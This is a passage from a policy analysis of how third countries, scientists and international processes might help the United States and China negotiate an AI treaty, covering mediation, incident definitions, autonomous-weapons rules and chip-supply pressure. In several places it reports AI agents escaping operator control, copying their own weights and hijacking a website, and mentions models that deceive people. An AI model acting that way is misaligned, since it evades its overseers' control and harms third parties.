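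Pax Silica could make mediation harder for most of these candidates. The EU joined in June, after India, Singapore, Britain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In July China launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that, according to Brookings, tells governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The draft does not name China, and it is unclear whether Washington sent it. If Washington adopted that position, a country could still carry messages to Beijing but would struggle to present itself as equally close to both.

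Singapore has the best balance of access and skill. It hosts an annual defence conference at which American and Chinese officials often meet, and its government brought AI researchers from both countries together in April 2025. It also has a direct stake, because the American chip rule of November restricts exports to it. It is too small to put pressure on either side, so it could only carry messages and help with drafting.

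Britain would be more useful drafting the treaty than inspecting compliance with it. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and Dahlman mentions a British project with Norway on how to show that a nuclear warhead has been dismantled without revealing its design. Inspecting a data centre poses a similar problem. But Britain shares intelligence with the United States, so Beijing would assume that whatever British inspectors saw would reach Washington.

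In the Gulf, Qatar has more experience of mediation than the United Arab Emirates. It hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban. The Emirates have a larger AI industry and are building one of the world's largest AI campuses with American companies and chips. Washington could stop the supply of chips, so China might doubt that the Emirates would report an American breach of the treaty.

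A UN Secretary-General has mediated between the two countries before. In January 1955 Dag Hammarskjöld flew to Beijing to seek the release of eleven American airmen whom China had jailed as spies. The People's Republic was not yet in the UN and had rejected a General Assembly resolution condemning it, so Hammarskjöld relied on the authority of his own office. China freed the men that summer as it opened ambassadorial talks with the United States. Washington now rejects a UN role in governing AI, but it might accept a similar private visit. António Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and both countries can veto candidates to replace him, so his successor should at least be tolerable to both.

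### Scientists who already meet

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and security in October 2019 and have held twelve rounds, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student's prize essay. Private foundations fund the dialogue. Its most tangible product, a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, is useful groundwork for a treaty.

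At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading researchers discuss technical dangers. They have met five times since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines, which included AI systems that copy themselves without human approval and AI that helps to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed models that deceive people. A separate meeting in Singapore in April 2025 produced a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from eleven countries.

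These scientists do some of a mediator's work, although no government has appointed them. *Formal and Quasi Mediators in International Disputes* (1991) uses the term "quasi-mediator" for people or groups that do such work without being official mediators, even if they belong to one of the two sides. For example, a Chinese researcher might explain to an American colleague why Beijing would refuse a clause, so that diplomats don't propose it.

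The talks survived the collapse of official cooperation in 2025 because they did not depend on either government's money or approval, but that independence also weakens them. China Focus notes that there is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. Chinese institutions are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreigners wonder whether they speak freely. Sweden's seismologists had an official channel because they reported to a conference of governments. Dahlman argues that occasional meetings and publications are not enough for substantial progress on verification.

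Washington and Beijing could change this by asking an existing group for a specific piece of work, such as a list of reportable incidents with a test for each, and promising to respond to it. Neither government would have to accept the result.

### Whether two governments that talk need a go-between

The main argument against looking for a mediator is that Trump and Xi arranged the 2026 talks themselves. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the two sides held "the first AI Dialogue" during Xi's September visit, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the talks went ahead while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The two governments can evidently explore ideas in private without an intermediary like Yahya Khan. Washington also suggested that American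 and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. That plan would leave no place for outside inspectors.

There is a strong case against a mediator that only carries messages. Nixon stopped needing Pakistan once Kissinger could talk to Zhou directly, and a third government can leak information or pursue its own aims. But a mediator could also help draft technical clauses, which leaders rarely do themselves. The German Marshall Fund noted before the September summit that AI was just one item on a crowded agenda. The two governments have still not published a definition of an AI incident.

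Direct contact can also stop, as it did between the two armed forces in 2022 and 2023. A third country can then pass messages between the two sides. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Washington used an encrypted fax machine in the Swiss embassy in Tehran to warn Iran against escalating, and Iran replied the same way. If Beijing refused a call from Washington about an escaped AI agent, a Swiss official could deliver the technical details without asking China to resume talks. China might still ignore them, but it would not have to be seen taking an American call.

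Outsiders could add most by carrying out inspections, but they would also find it hardest to win acceptance in that role. Swiss or Singaporean engineers could read the meters in a Chinese data centre and tell Washington only whether the readings were within the limit. The United States and China would both have to believe that the engineers were competent, had not taken bribes and could keep their computers safe from the other side's spies. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to send their own inspectors.

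The choice of inspectors matters too. After the Korean War, teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia checked that neither side was bringing in more troops and weapons than the armistice allowed. The American-led command had chosen the Swedes and the Swiss, and the North Koreans and the Chinese the Poles and the Czechoslovaks. With two countries chosen by each side, the four often could not agree on whether anyone had broken the rules. In 1956 the American-led command made the teams in South Korea leave. The Hague tribunal avoided that deadlock by including members from countries outside the dispute, who could form a majority with either side.

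The United States and China could rely less on a mediator's judgement if all three countries analysed the same data, as centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington did in the seismologists' trial of 1984. Sealed meters could send a data centre's total power use to Washington, Beijing and Singapore at the same time. That figure would reveal little about a company's methods. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about what it meant, they could ask for Singapore's analysis, and Singaporean engineers could visit the site to check that nobody had tampered with the meter.

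## What rules made by others could supply as precedent

Countries that never mediate between Washington and Beijing can still help them by writing rules that the two governments later copy. A precedent here means a definition, testing standard, reporting duty, institution or habit of meeting that they could adopt. It makes a treaty easier to write but, unlike pressure, does not make one harder to refuse.

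Existing wording saves time if leaders want to sign something soon after an incident, and it lets a negotiator propose a clause that the rival did not draft. If companies or armies already follow the rule, both governments can also see roughly how much it would burden them.

The United States has already borrowed a definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD published the definition in 2019, and Congress put almost the same words into a law that took effect in January 2021. Trump's "super intelligence" order relies on existing law for its definition. A treaty could use the OECD wording whether it called the technology "AI" or "super intelligence". China does not belong to the OECD, but in 2019 it endorsed G20 principles drawn from the document that contains the definition.

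### Ten processes and what each offers

A parallel process is a negotiation, law or institution on AI that does not depend on a US–China agreement. The table lists the ten most relevant.

| Process | Date | Legal force | United States and China | Piece to reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM meetings on military AI | 2023, 2024 and February 2026 | Political commitments | Both endorsed the first text, only the US the second, neither the third | Wording on nuclear decisions |
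| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force August 2024; code July 2025 | Act binds companies; code is voluntary | Neither is a party; several American developers signed the code | Incident categories and deadlines |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | Treaty | US signed but has not ratified; China has not signed | Definition of AI |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | None | US belongs; China does not | Joint tests |
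| Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | None | Researchers from both took part | Research agenda |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Political commitment | Both endorsed it | Shared testing tools |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | First report and session, July 2026 | None | US opposed the panel but attended the dialogue; China backed both | Shared evidence |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Treaty among its members | China founded it; US stayed out | A permanent staff |
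| Security Council meeting | 23 September 2026 | None | Both spoke | Proposal for a common incident definition |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Text agreed 4 September 2026; next step 21 November | None so far | Both joined the consensus | Account of human control |

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the ten that directly binds AI companies. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them by 16 months, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues of the Brookings Institution in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The code of practice gives developers of general-purpose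 models a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included none of the leading Chinese developers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect national security, so it provides no rules for armies or intelligence agencies. Its definition of AI follows wording that the OECD revised in 2023.

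India hosted the fourth in a series of AI summits that Britain began in 2023. By 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the first since 2023 that both the United States and China had supported. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios told the summit that Washington still rejected global governance of AI. One of the declaration's initiatives is a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for testing AI. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent has promised could start with tests from this collection, since neither government would have to reveal its own.

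The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, including researchers from both countries. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In its first report, described by Tanner and colleagues, the panel warns that by the time the evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Negotiators discussing a cap on computing power could start from these figures, which neither government produced. The panel deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

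The Global Dialogue brought all 193 UN members together in Geneva in July, but it may not last. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent an adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked helping countries build AI capacity as the Dialogue's top priority, while most other groups put safety first.

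At the Security Council in September, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman wanted a fast system for classifying incidents. Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared governance. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

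The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) meetings lost support over time. The United States and China endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, China declined to endorse a more detailed text. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of twenty principles, but China and the United States did not.

A useful provision in the Seoul text calls for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi affirmed a narrower version with Biden in Lima, which shows that China may accept in a bilateral statement part of what it has declined to endorse in a larger meeting. The diplomats in Lima did not necessarily borrow from Seoul, since the United States, Britain and France had taken a similar position in 2022. Seoul's word "informing"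 would also help with false missile warnings from an AI system, which the Lima commitment does not cover.

Two of these processes could supply methods for technical talks. The Singapore Consensus sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work that rivals could share, because each benefits if the other's systems are safer. The network of AI safety institutes changed its name in late 2025 and now emphasises measurement. Its members have run the same tests in several countries to see where the results differ. One exercise tested whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Mandarin. China is outside the network, but in July a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. The network and the Chinese initiative could exchange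 tests without merging.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. WAICO's staff could translate documents, collect reports and organise meetings, but Washington would hardly entrust a treaty to a body that Beijing founded and hosts.

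### From European incident reports to the incident channel

Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents but have published no definition of one. The EU has a definition and deadlines. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
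- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises those models for the European Commission. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents signatories should report and sets deadlines for their first reports.

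| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies its own weights to the outside | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The code then calls for an update at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

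The two governments could adapt these rules for the incident channel in a few steps. American companies that signed the code already need staff who can recognise a reportable incident and describe its cause. The US government could require these companies to send copies of their most serious reports to an American agency, which would remove commercial secrets and pass on a summary. China's Cyberspace Administration already receives reports of network incidents and grades them by thresholds such as the number of people whose data has leaked. The two governments would then attach a common list of incidents to their agreement. They would probably drop the European category on fundamental rights, because they disagree about what those rights are.

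An American agent that copied itself to a server in Shanghai would clearly fit the borrowed list, but the European deadline of five days would be far too long. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July break-in five days after Hugging Face reported it. If OpenAI learned of its models' role only after that report, it would have met the deadline. A bilateral treaty would need a deadline closer to 24 hours, at least for a short first warning.

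An attack that used an altered Chinese open-weight model against an American hospital is a harder case. The hospital would be critical infrastructure, but the developer might not know its model was involved. The code asks companies to look for evidence in places such as police reports, the press and incident databases. A treaty could go further and let the victim's government send an inquiry that the developer's government must answer within a few days. Chinese officials could then help identify the model without accepting blame for the attack.

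The list would omit an unreleased model that can break into a widely used operating system, since it has not harmed anyone. It would also omit the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A duty to report every hazard would require each government to reveal its best discoveries to its rival. The two governments might accept a much narrower duty to warn of a flaw once a fix exists.

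Negotiators should not copy the AI Act's threshold for deciding which developers have to report. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 is far above that threshold and DeepSeek-V3.2 is below it, although the two are about equally capable. The Commission can add smaller models by name, but a treaty that used the threshold alone would impose most of the reporting on American companies.

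No list will cover every case, so the World Health Organization has officials answer four questions about an unfamiliar outbreak: whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the organisation. Under a similar test for AI, officials might ask whether the harm is serious, whether the system has left its operator's control, whether it could reach another country, and whether a warning would help that country protect itself. The answer to at least two of these questions would be yes for the July escape.

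Yang also favours comparing AI to disease. A hotline suits nuclear weapons because a handful of states hold them in known places, but AI models spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. A serious incident may therefore start in a third country. If that country already used the same definition as Washington and Beijing, both could act on its report more easily.

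Definitions are converging in Europe and the United States. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion among unnamed officials and experts. Participants said that California and New York had coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and they discussed encouraging wider use of the OECD's system for classifying incidents. They also warned that different reporting methods could make incidents impossible to compare across jurisdictions.

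The European reporting duty has hardly any public record yet because the reports are confidential. The German Marshall Fund links to a September Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in a previously undisclosed breakout. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company had told the AI Office, or whether it was required to. The Act mainly covers models on the European market and may not apply to one that escapes during testing. A treaty would have to cover such models explicitly, since they caused the incident that helped bring about the channel.

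### From the Geneva weapons talks to "human involvement"

Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. A day later, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The 1980 treaty has 128 members, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

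From 2024 the experts' Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, had them work on a single draft, which he kept revising over thirty days of formal meetings. They adopted the result by consensus on 4 September 2026, so both the United States and China accepted a text that began with a third country's draft. The following week, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as "critical advances in our collective thinking". The Chinese delegate welcomed the report in a few sentences that did not mention human control.

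The text describes the weapons it covers as systems that can identify, select and attack a target without a person stepping in. Before the experts adopted it, the chairman explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that what matters is what the system can do, not what it was designed to do. He gave the example of a crew that picks out a particular formation of tanks and fires a missile that selects which of them to hit. In that case, people have chosen the group of targets. If the crew instead sets the missile to search for any tank in an area, he said, the machine makes the choice and the weapon falls within the description.

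A treaty could use that distinction to give "involved" two meanings. An officer would have to identify the formation if the missile is aimed at a known one, or set limits on the search in advance if the missile searches for its target. The experts' draft of December 2025, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists possible limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also says people must be able to deactivate the weapon in time and that the weapon must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

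Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for air-defence radars within an area of twenty square kilometres, for three hours, and lets it attack no more than two. An inspector or a court could later compare the drone's record with those four limits. Another commander sends a drone over a city for a day to destroy any vehicle it judges to be military. Bessent's wording would allow both missions, because an officer launched each drone. The December draft would make the second commander set limits, but a whole city and a whole day are still limits. Washington and Beijing would have to add maximum figures, or at least a duty to write the limits down and keep the record.

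The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants to limit what autonomous weapons may target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning those that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, and a machine that detected the first change might miss the second. Earlier versions of the chairman's text included the restriction to military objects, but he had dropped it by July.

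Negotiators removed more from the text during the last week of talks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption, and Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France said that the limit on weapons changing their own missions still needed work. Greece's delegate had preferred the earlier phrase "human judgment and control" but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If Washington and Beijing wanted a rule that an officer could follow, they would do better to copy the December draft than the text they both adopted.

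China might instead offer its own definition. In a 2022 working paper, it classed autonomous weapons as "unacceptable" only if they have all five of the features it listed, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn and expand its own abilities. Any drone that can be switched off would therefore be acceptable, and a ban using this definition would forbid almost nothing that an army would want to build. American policy is also changing. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

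Any version of the Geneva text would leave part of Bessent's promise undefined. The text covers weapons that attack without human intervention, but not software that only recommends targets. A treaty would need a separate rule for the officer who approves those recommendations, such as a minimum time for examining the evidence.

At the September meeting, the American delegate suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, as a confidence-building measure. This modest step would need no new definitions. India wanted a forum where states could compare how they carry out the agreed elements. The American and Chinese armed forces could begin such an exchange without waiting two years for the Geneva text.

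### Rival camps

These processes will be less useful as common ground if they split into American and Chinese camps, and some have begun to. Participants in the July discussion worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, would lead people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. They noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was more for show than for making commitments. Several also wondered what Pax Silica offered, since it had no public plan. Some expected the two countries to adopt different technical standards for AI agents, which could make it hard for investigators to trace an agent built to a standard they didn't know.

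The camps still overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration and joined the consensus in Geneva. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, compared the two countries' AI action plans and found them converging in three core aspects of policy.

Governments can also adopt a rival camp's wording more easily than they can join its institutions. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit in Britain, groups dangers into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. According to participants in the July discussion, the same categories now appear in Chinese AI law and guide work on tracking risks. Chinese officials did not have to join a Western institution to use them. An American president who rejects global governance could likewise put a paragraph from Geneva into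 a bilateral treaty without naming its source.

The larger difficulty may be that outside processes depend on the two powers as much as the two powers depend on them. The same participants doubted that the UN would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. If negotiators at the UN and in bilateral talks wait for each other, neither forum will produce a text.

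### Vague texts and an Irish resolution

Countries often agree on a text because each can read it in its own way. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the delegates' statements justify the question. Russia said that each state should decide for itself how to control its weapons. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording on control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. If every army can go on as before, the text is a weak precedent for a treaty. It could even do harm, because a government that wanted to avoid a stricter rule could claim that the matter had been settled in Geneva.

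Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) takes a more hopeful view. It finds that the September report falls short of the progress made in the talks but is enough to start negotiating a treaty. The history of nuclear weapons gives this view some support.

In October 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States was wary because it wanted to be free to make nuclear-sharing arrangements with its allies. Aiken proposed new wording each year, and on 4 December 1961 the Assembly adopted his resolution unanimously. It called for an agreement under which countries with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them, or the information needed to make them, and other countries would not make or acquire them.

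The resolution was not binding and did not define "control". The United States thought it could still base its own weapons in Europe under American guard. The Soviet Union wanted to rule out a planned NATO fleet in which members would share nuclear missiles. Two rival draft treaties appeared in 1965, and the dispute over the fleet held up the talks until the United States dropped the plan. On 24 August 1967 the two countries submitted identical drafts, whose first two articles closely followed Aiken's bargain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and Ireland signed first. China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, did not join until 1992.

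Aiken's vague text gave the two superpowers a structure that both had already voted for, but they still had to settle the hardest point between themselves. The treaty came almost ten years after his first proposal. Its central bargain also helped, because it kept nuclear weapons from other countries without reducing the number that either superpower could build.

An AI agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists would appeal in the same way to Washington and Beijing, and Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons could be its starting text. None of the ten processes has produced a comparable text for limiting the models the two countries train themselves.

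## How much pressure other countries can exert

Even with a treaty text ready to sign, the United States and China would each still need a reason to sign it. Other countries might create one by applying pressure, which means making refusal more damaging or agreement more rewarding. South Korea, for example, could threaten to stop selling memory chips to a country that refused inspections, or promise a steady supply to one that accepted them.

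The earlier model of the race gives a rough idea of the pressure needed. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 10% expects 3.6 from racing alone and 3 from joint restraint, so if its rival holds back, it will do the same only if the penalty for racing exceeds 0.6. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth nothing, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.9. A penalty of 1 on any country that raced would therefore make restraint the better choice for both. But if each government saw only a one in three chance that other countries would impose the penalty, those countries would have to threaten a penalty of 3 for the same effect. Penalizing only China would leave the United States free to race and win.

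### What other countries control

The table lists the main sources of pressure, with rough estimates of how soon each would have an effect.

| Source of pressure | Main holders | Time to take effect | Main cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands | Years | Lost sales, and retaliation by either power |
| High-speed memory | South Korea | Months | Lost sales, and risk to American protection |
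| Chip materials | Japan | Weeks to months | Customers who find other suppliers |
| Chip manufacturing | Taiwan | Months | Risk to American military support |
| Access to customers | EU, India | Months to years | Lost services, and American tariffs |
| Sites, energy and capital | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Years | Loss of American chips |
| Votes and public shaming | Almost any country | Uncertain | Usually small |

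The countries that supply the chip industry look the most powerful. *Why Conservatives should take AI seriously* (Balayev, 2026) counts Dutch equipment and Taiwanese manufacturing among the assets that give allied countries "substantial leverage" together. The Dutch, South Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese governments could give Washington and Beijing six months to open talks on a training limit and, if the deadline passed, refuse export licences for machines, memory, materials and finished chips until the talks began. A halt in memory sales would stop most production of new AI chips within months. Withholding lithography machines, which print the circuits, would take years to have much effect, because factories would keep using the ones they have. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the United States would keep its thirteen-to-one lead.

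The United States could respond quickly to pressure from the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML relies on a San Diego plant to build the light sources for its most advanced chipmaking machines. South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support, and their chip factories depend on American tools.

The suppliers have less left to withhold from China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there, and American rules have blocked sales of the best memory chips since December 2024. The suppliers could instead offer Beijing a valuable reward for signing by resuming sales. Washington would have to agree, because American export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology.

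Japan tried this kind of pressure in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korea did not back down. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new Korean president offered a compromise on the labour dispute. By then Korean companies had cut their purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, by more than four-fifths.

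China can retaliate quickly, as the Netherlands learned in 2025. In September the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers ran short of chips, Honda cut production in North America, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. SIPRI describes China's use of export controls since 2020 as "retaliatory and coercive", so other suppliers should expect similar treatment.

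Frequent use of such controls could also weaken the joint controls on weapons technology that exporting countries have long applied to every buyer. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular countries could undermine the legitimacy of these arrangements.

### Markets, sites and votes

The EU can exert pressure by controlling access to its market of 450 million consumers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents, test its model, order changes and, as a last resort, take the model off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. To press for a treaty, the EU could pass a law admitting only models whose developers accept international inspection of their training. American and Chinese companies that wanted European customers would then have a reason to ask their own governments for an inspection agreement.

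Companies sometimes change a product to keep a market. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned four weeks later with an age check, clearer information about how OpenAI uses data and a form for objecting to that use. OpenAI did not have to change how capable its models were.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports two views on whether European rules can change the models themselves. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe, which costs little. The other is that many safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate European version would be expensive. A limit on training would rule out separate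 versions, because a developer would either exceed it or not. It would also give developers a much stronger reason to leave Europe. If they left, European companies would lose the best tools while their competitors elsewhere kept them.

India has more people than any other country, but the size of its market did not sway the Chinese government in 2020. After the deadly clash in the Galwan Valley, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had roughly 200 million Indian users. The two countries did not agree on border patrols until 2024, and there is little sign that the ban hastened the agreement. American companies such as Google and Meta gained many of TikTok's users. India would gain less from banning American AI models, because it would have to rely on Chinese models or weaker ones of its own.

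The Gulf states can offer land, energy and money for data centres, and their state funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The United Arab Emirates could require any company that builds there to admit inspectors, or offer cheap electricity to those that do. So far, though, Washington has mostly put pressure on the Emirates rather than the other way round. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments to reassure Washington, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Chatham House describes the Emirates, the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate data centre project, as choosing alignment with Washington "from a position of strength".

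The Gulf states can use China's open-weight models and computing services as an alternative to American ones. *Building an AI Alliance in the Middle East*, from the Center for the National Interest, doubts that any American strategy could drive China out of the region while China offers them. Having this alternative gives Gulf governments some bargaining power over prices and access, but they would lose much of it if they told both powers to slow down.

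Votes and shaming are easier ways to exert pressure, but they achieve less. The United States lost a UN vote on the scientific panel on AI 117–2 and did not change its policy. A vote may matter more to Beijing if developing countries are the ones complaining, because it presents itself as their champion.

### Plans for a coalition

A country that acts alone bears all the retaliation, so most proposals call for a group of middle powers. The proposals differ on what the group should do.

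Brookings proposes that middle powers cooperate, including through reciprocal public procurement, to keep a real choice between American and Chinese technology. It assumes that no middle power can match either country alone but that several together can preserve some independence. The plan needs no minimum membership because two countries can start buying from each other. It is not designed to force a treaty, but a government with other suppliers would have less to fear from an American or Chinese threat.

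Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need for cooperation and that Britain should help advance it. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026), which defines a middle power as any country of international influence other than the United States and China, recommends "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects, so a country could join a group on testing without joining one on chips.

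*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* would have middle powers build frontier models together. According to the Oxford Martin School, the plan assumes that pooled European and other computing capacity would be enough to produce a frontier model within a few years. It also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute at just 5%. Forethought, a research group that also wants middle powers to keep their influence, advises against the attempt because catching up with the United States seems very hard. It suggests that they instead build the factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors that powerful AI would need. Armstrong and his co-authors found that a third frontier developer could also make the race more dangerous.

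The most forceful plan is a draft agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Middle powers could begin it without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of their AI services. If a country's research crossed an agreed line, all members would jointly impose the same penalties, rising from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. As membership grew, so would the disadvantages of staying out, until each superpower could gain by joining while the other remained isolated.

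This agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% each of the world's economic output and population. The EU and India would together meet both thresholds, with about 21% of output and 23% of the population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily meet the economic threshold but have less than a tenth of the world's people. Without India, they would have to recruit at least four of the most populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

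Neither threshold measures control over chips. A coalition of the EU and India would include ASML but not the Korean memory makers or Taiwan's chip factories. The coalition could therefore take effect without the members it most needed, giving its opponents time to find other suppliers. The plan also depends on acting early, because a government that expected superintelligence to bring it total victory might accept even complete isolation for a few years.

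The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts more weight on suppliers. It argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could enforce a halt even if some countries did not join. Under the institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead such a coalition and use diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions against states that broke the rules. This is more plausible than a coalition against both countries, but it assumes that the United States and China have already reached the agreement that outside pressure is meant to bring about.

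### American pressure on Europe's rules

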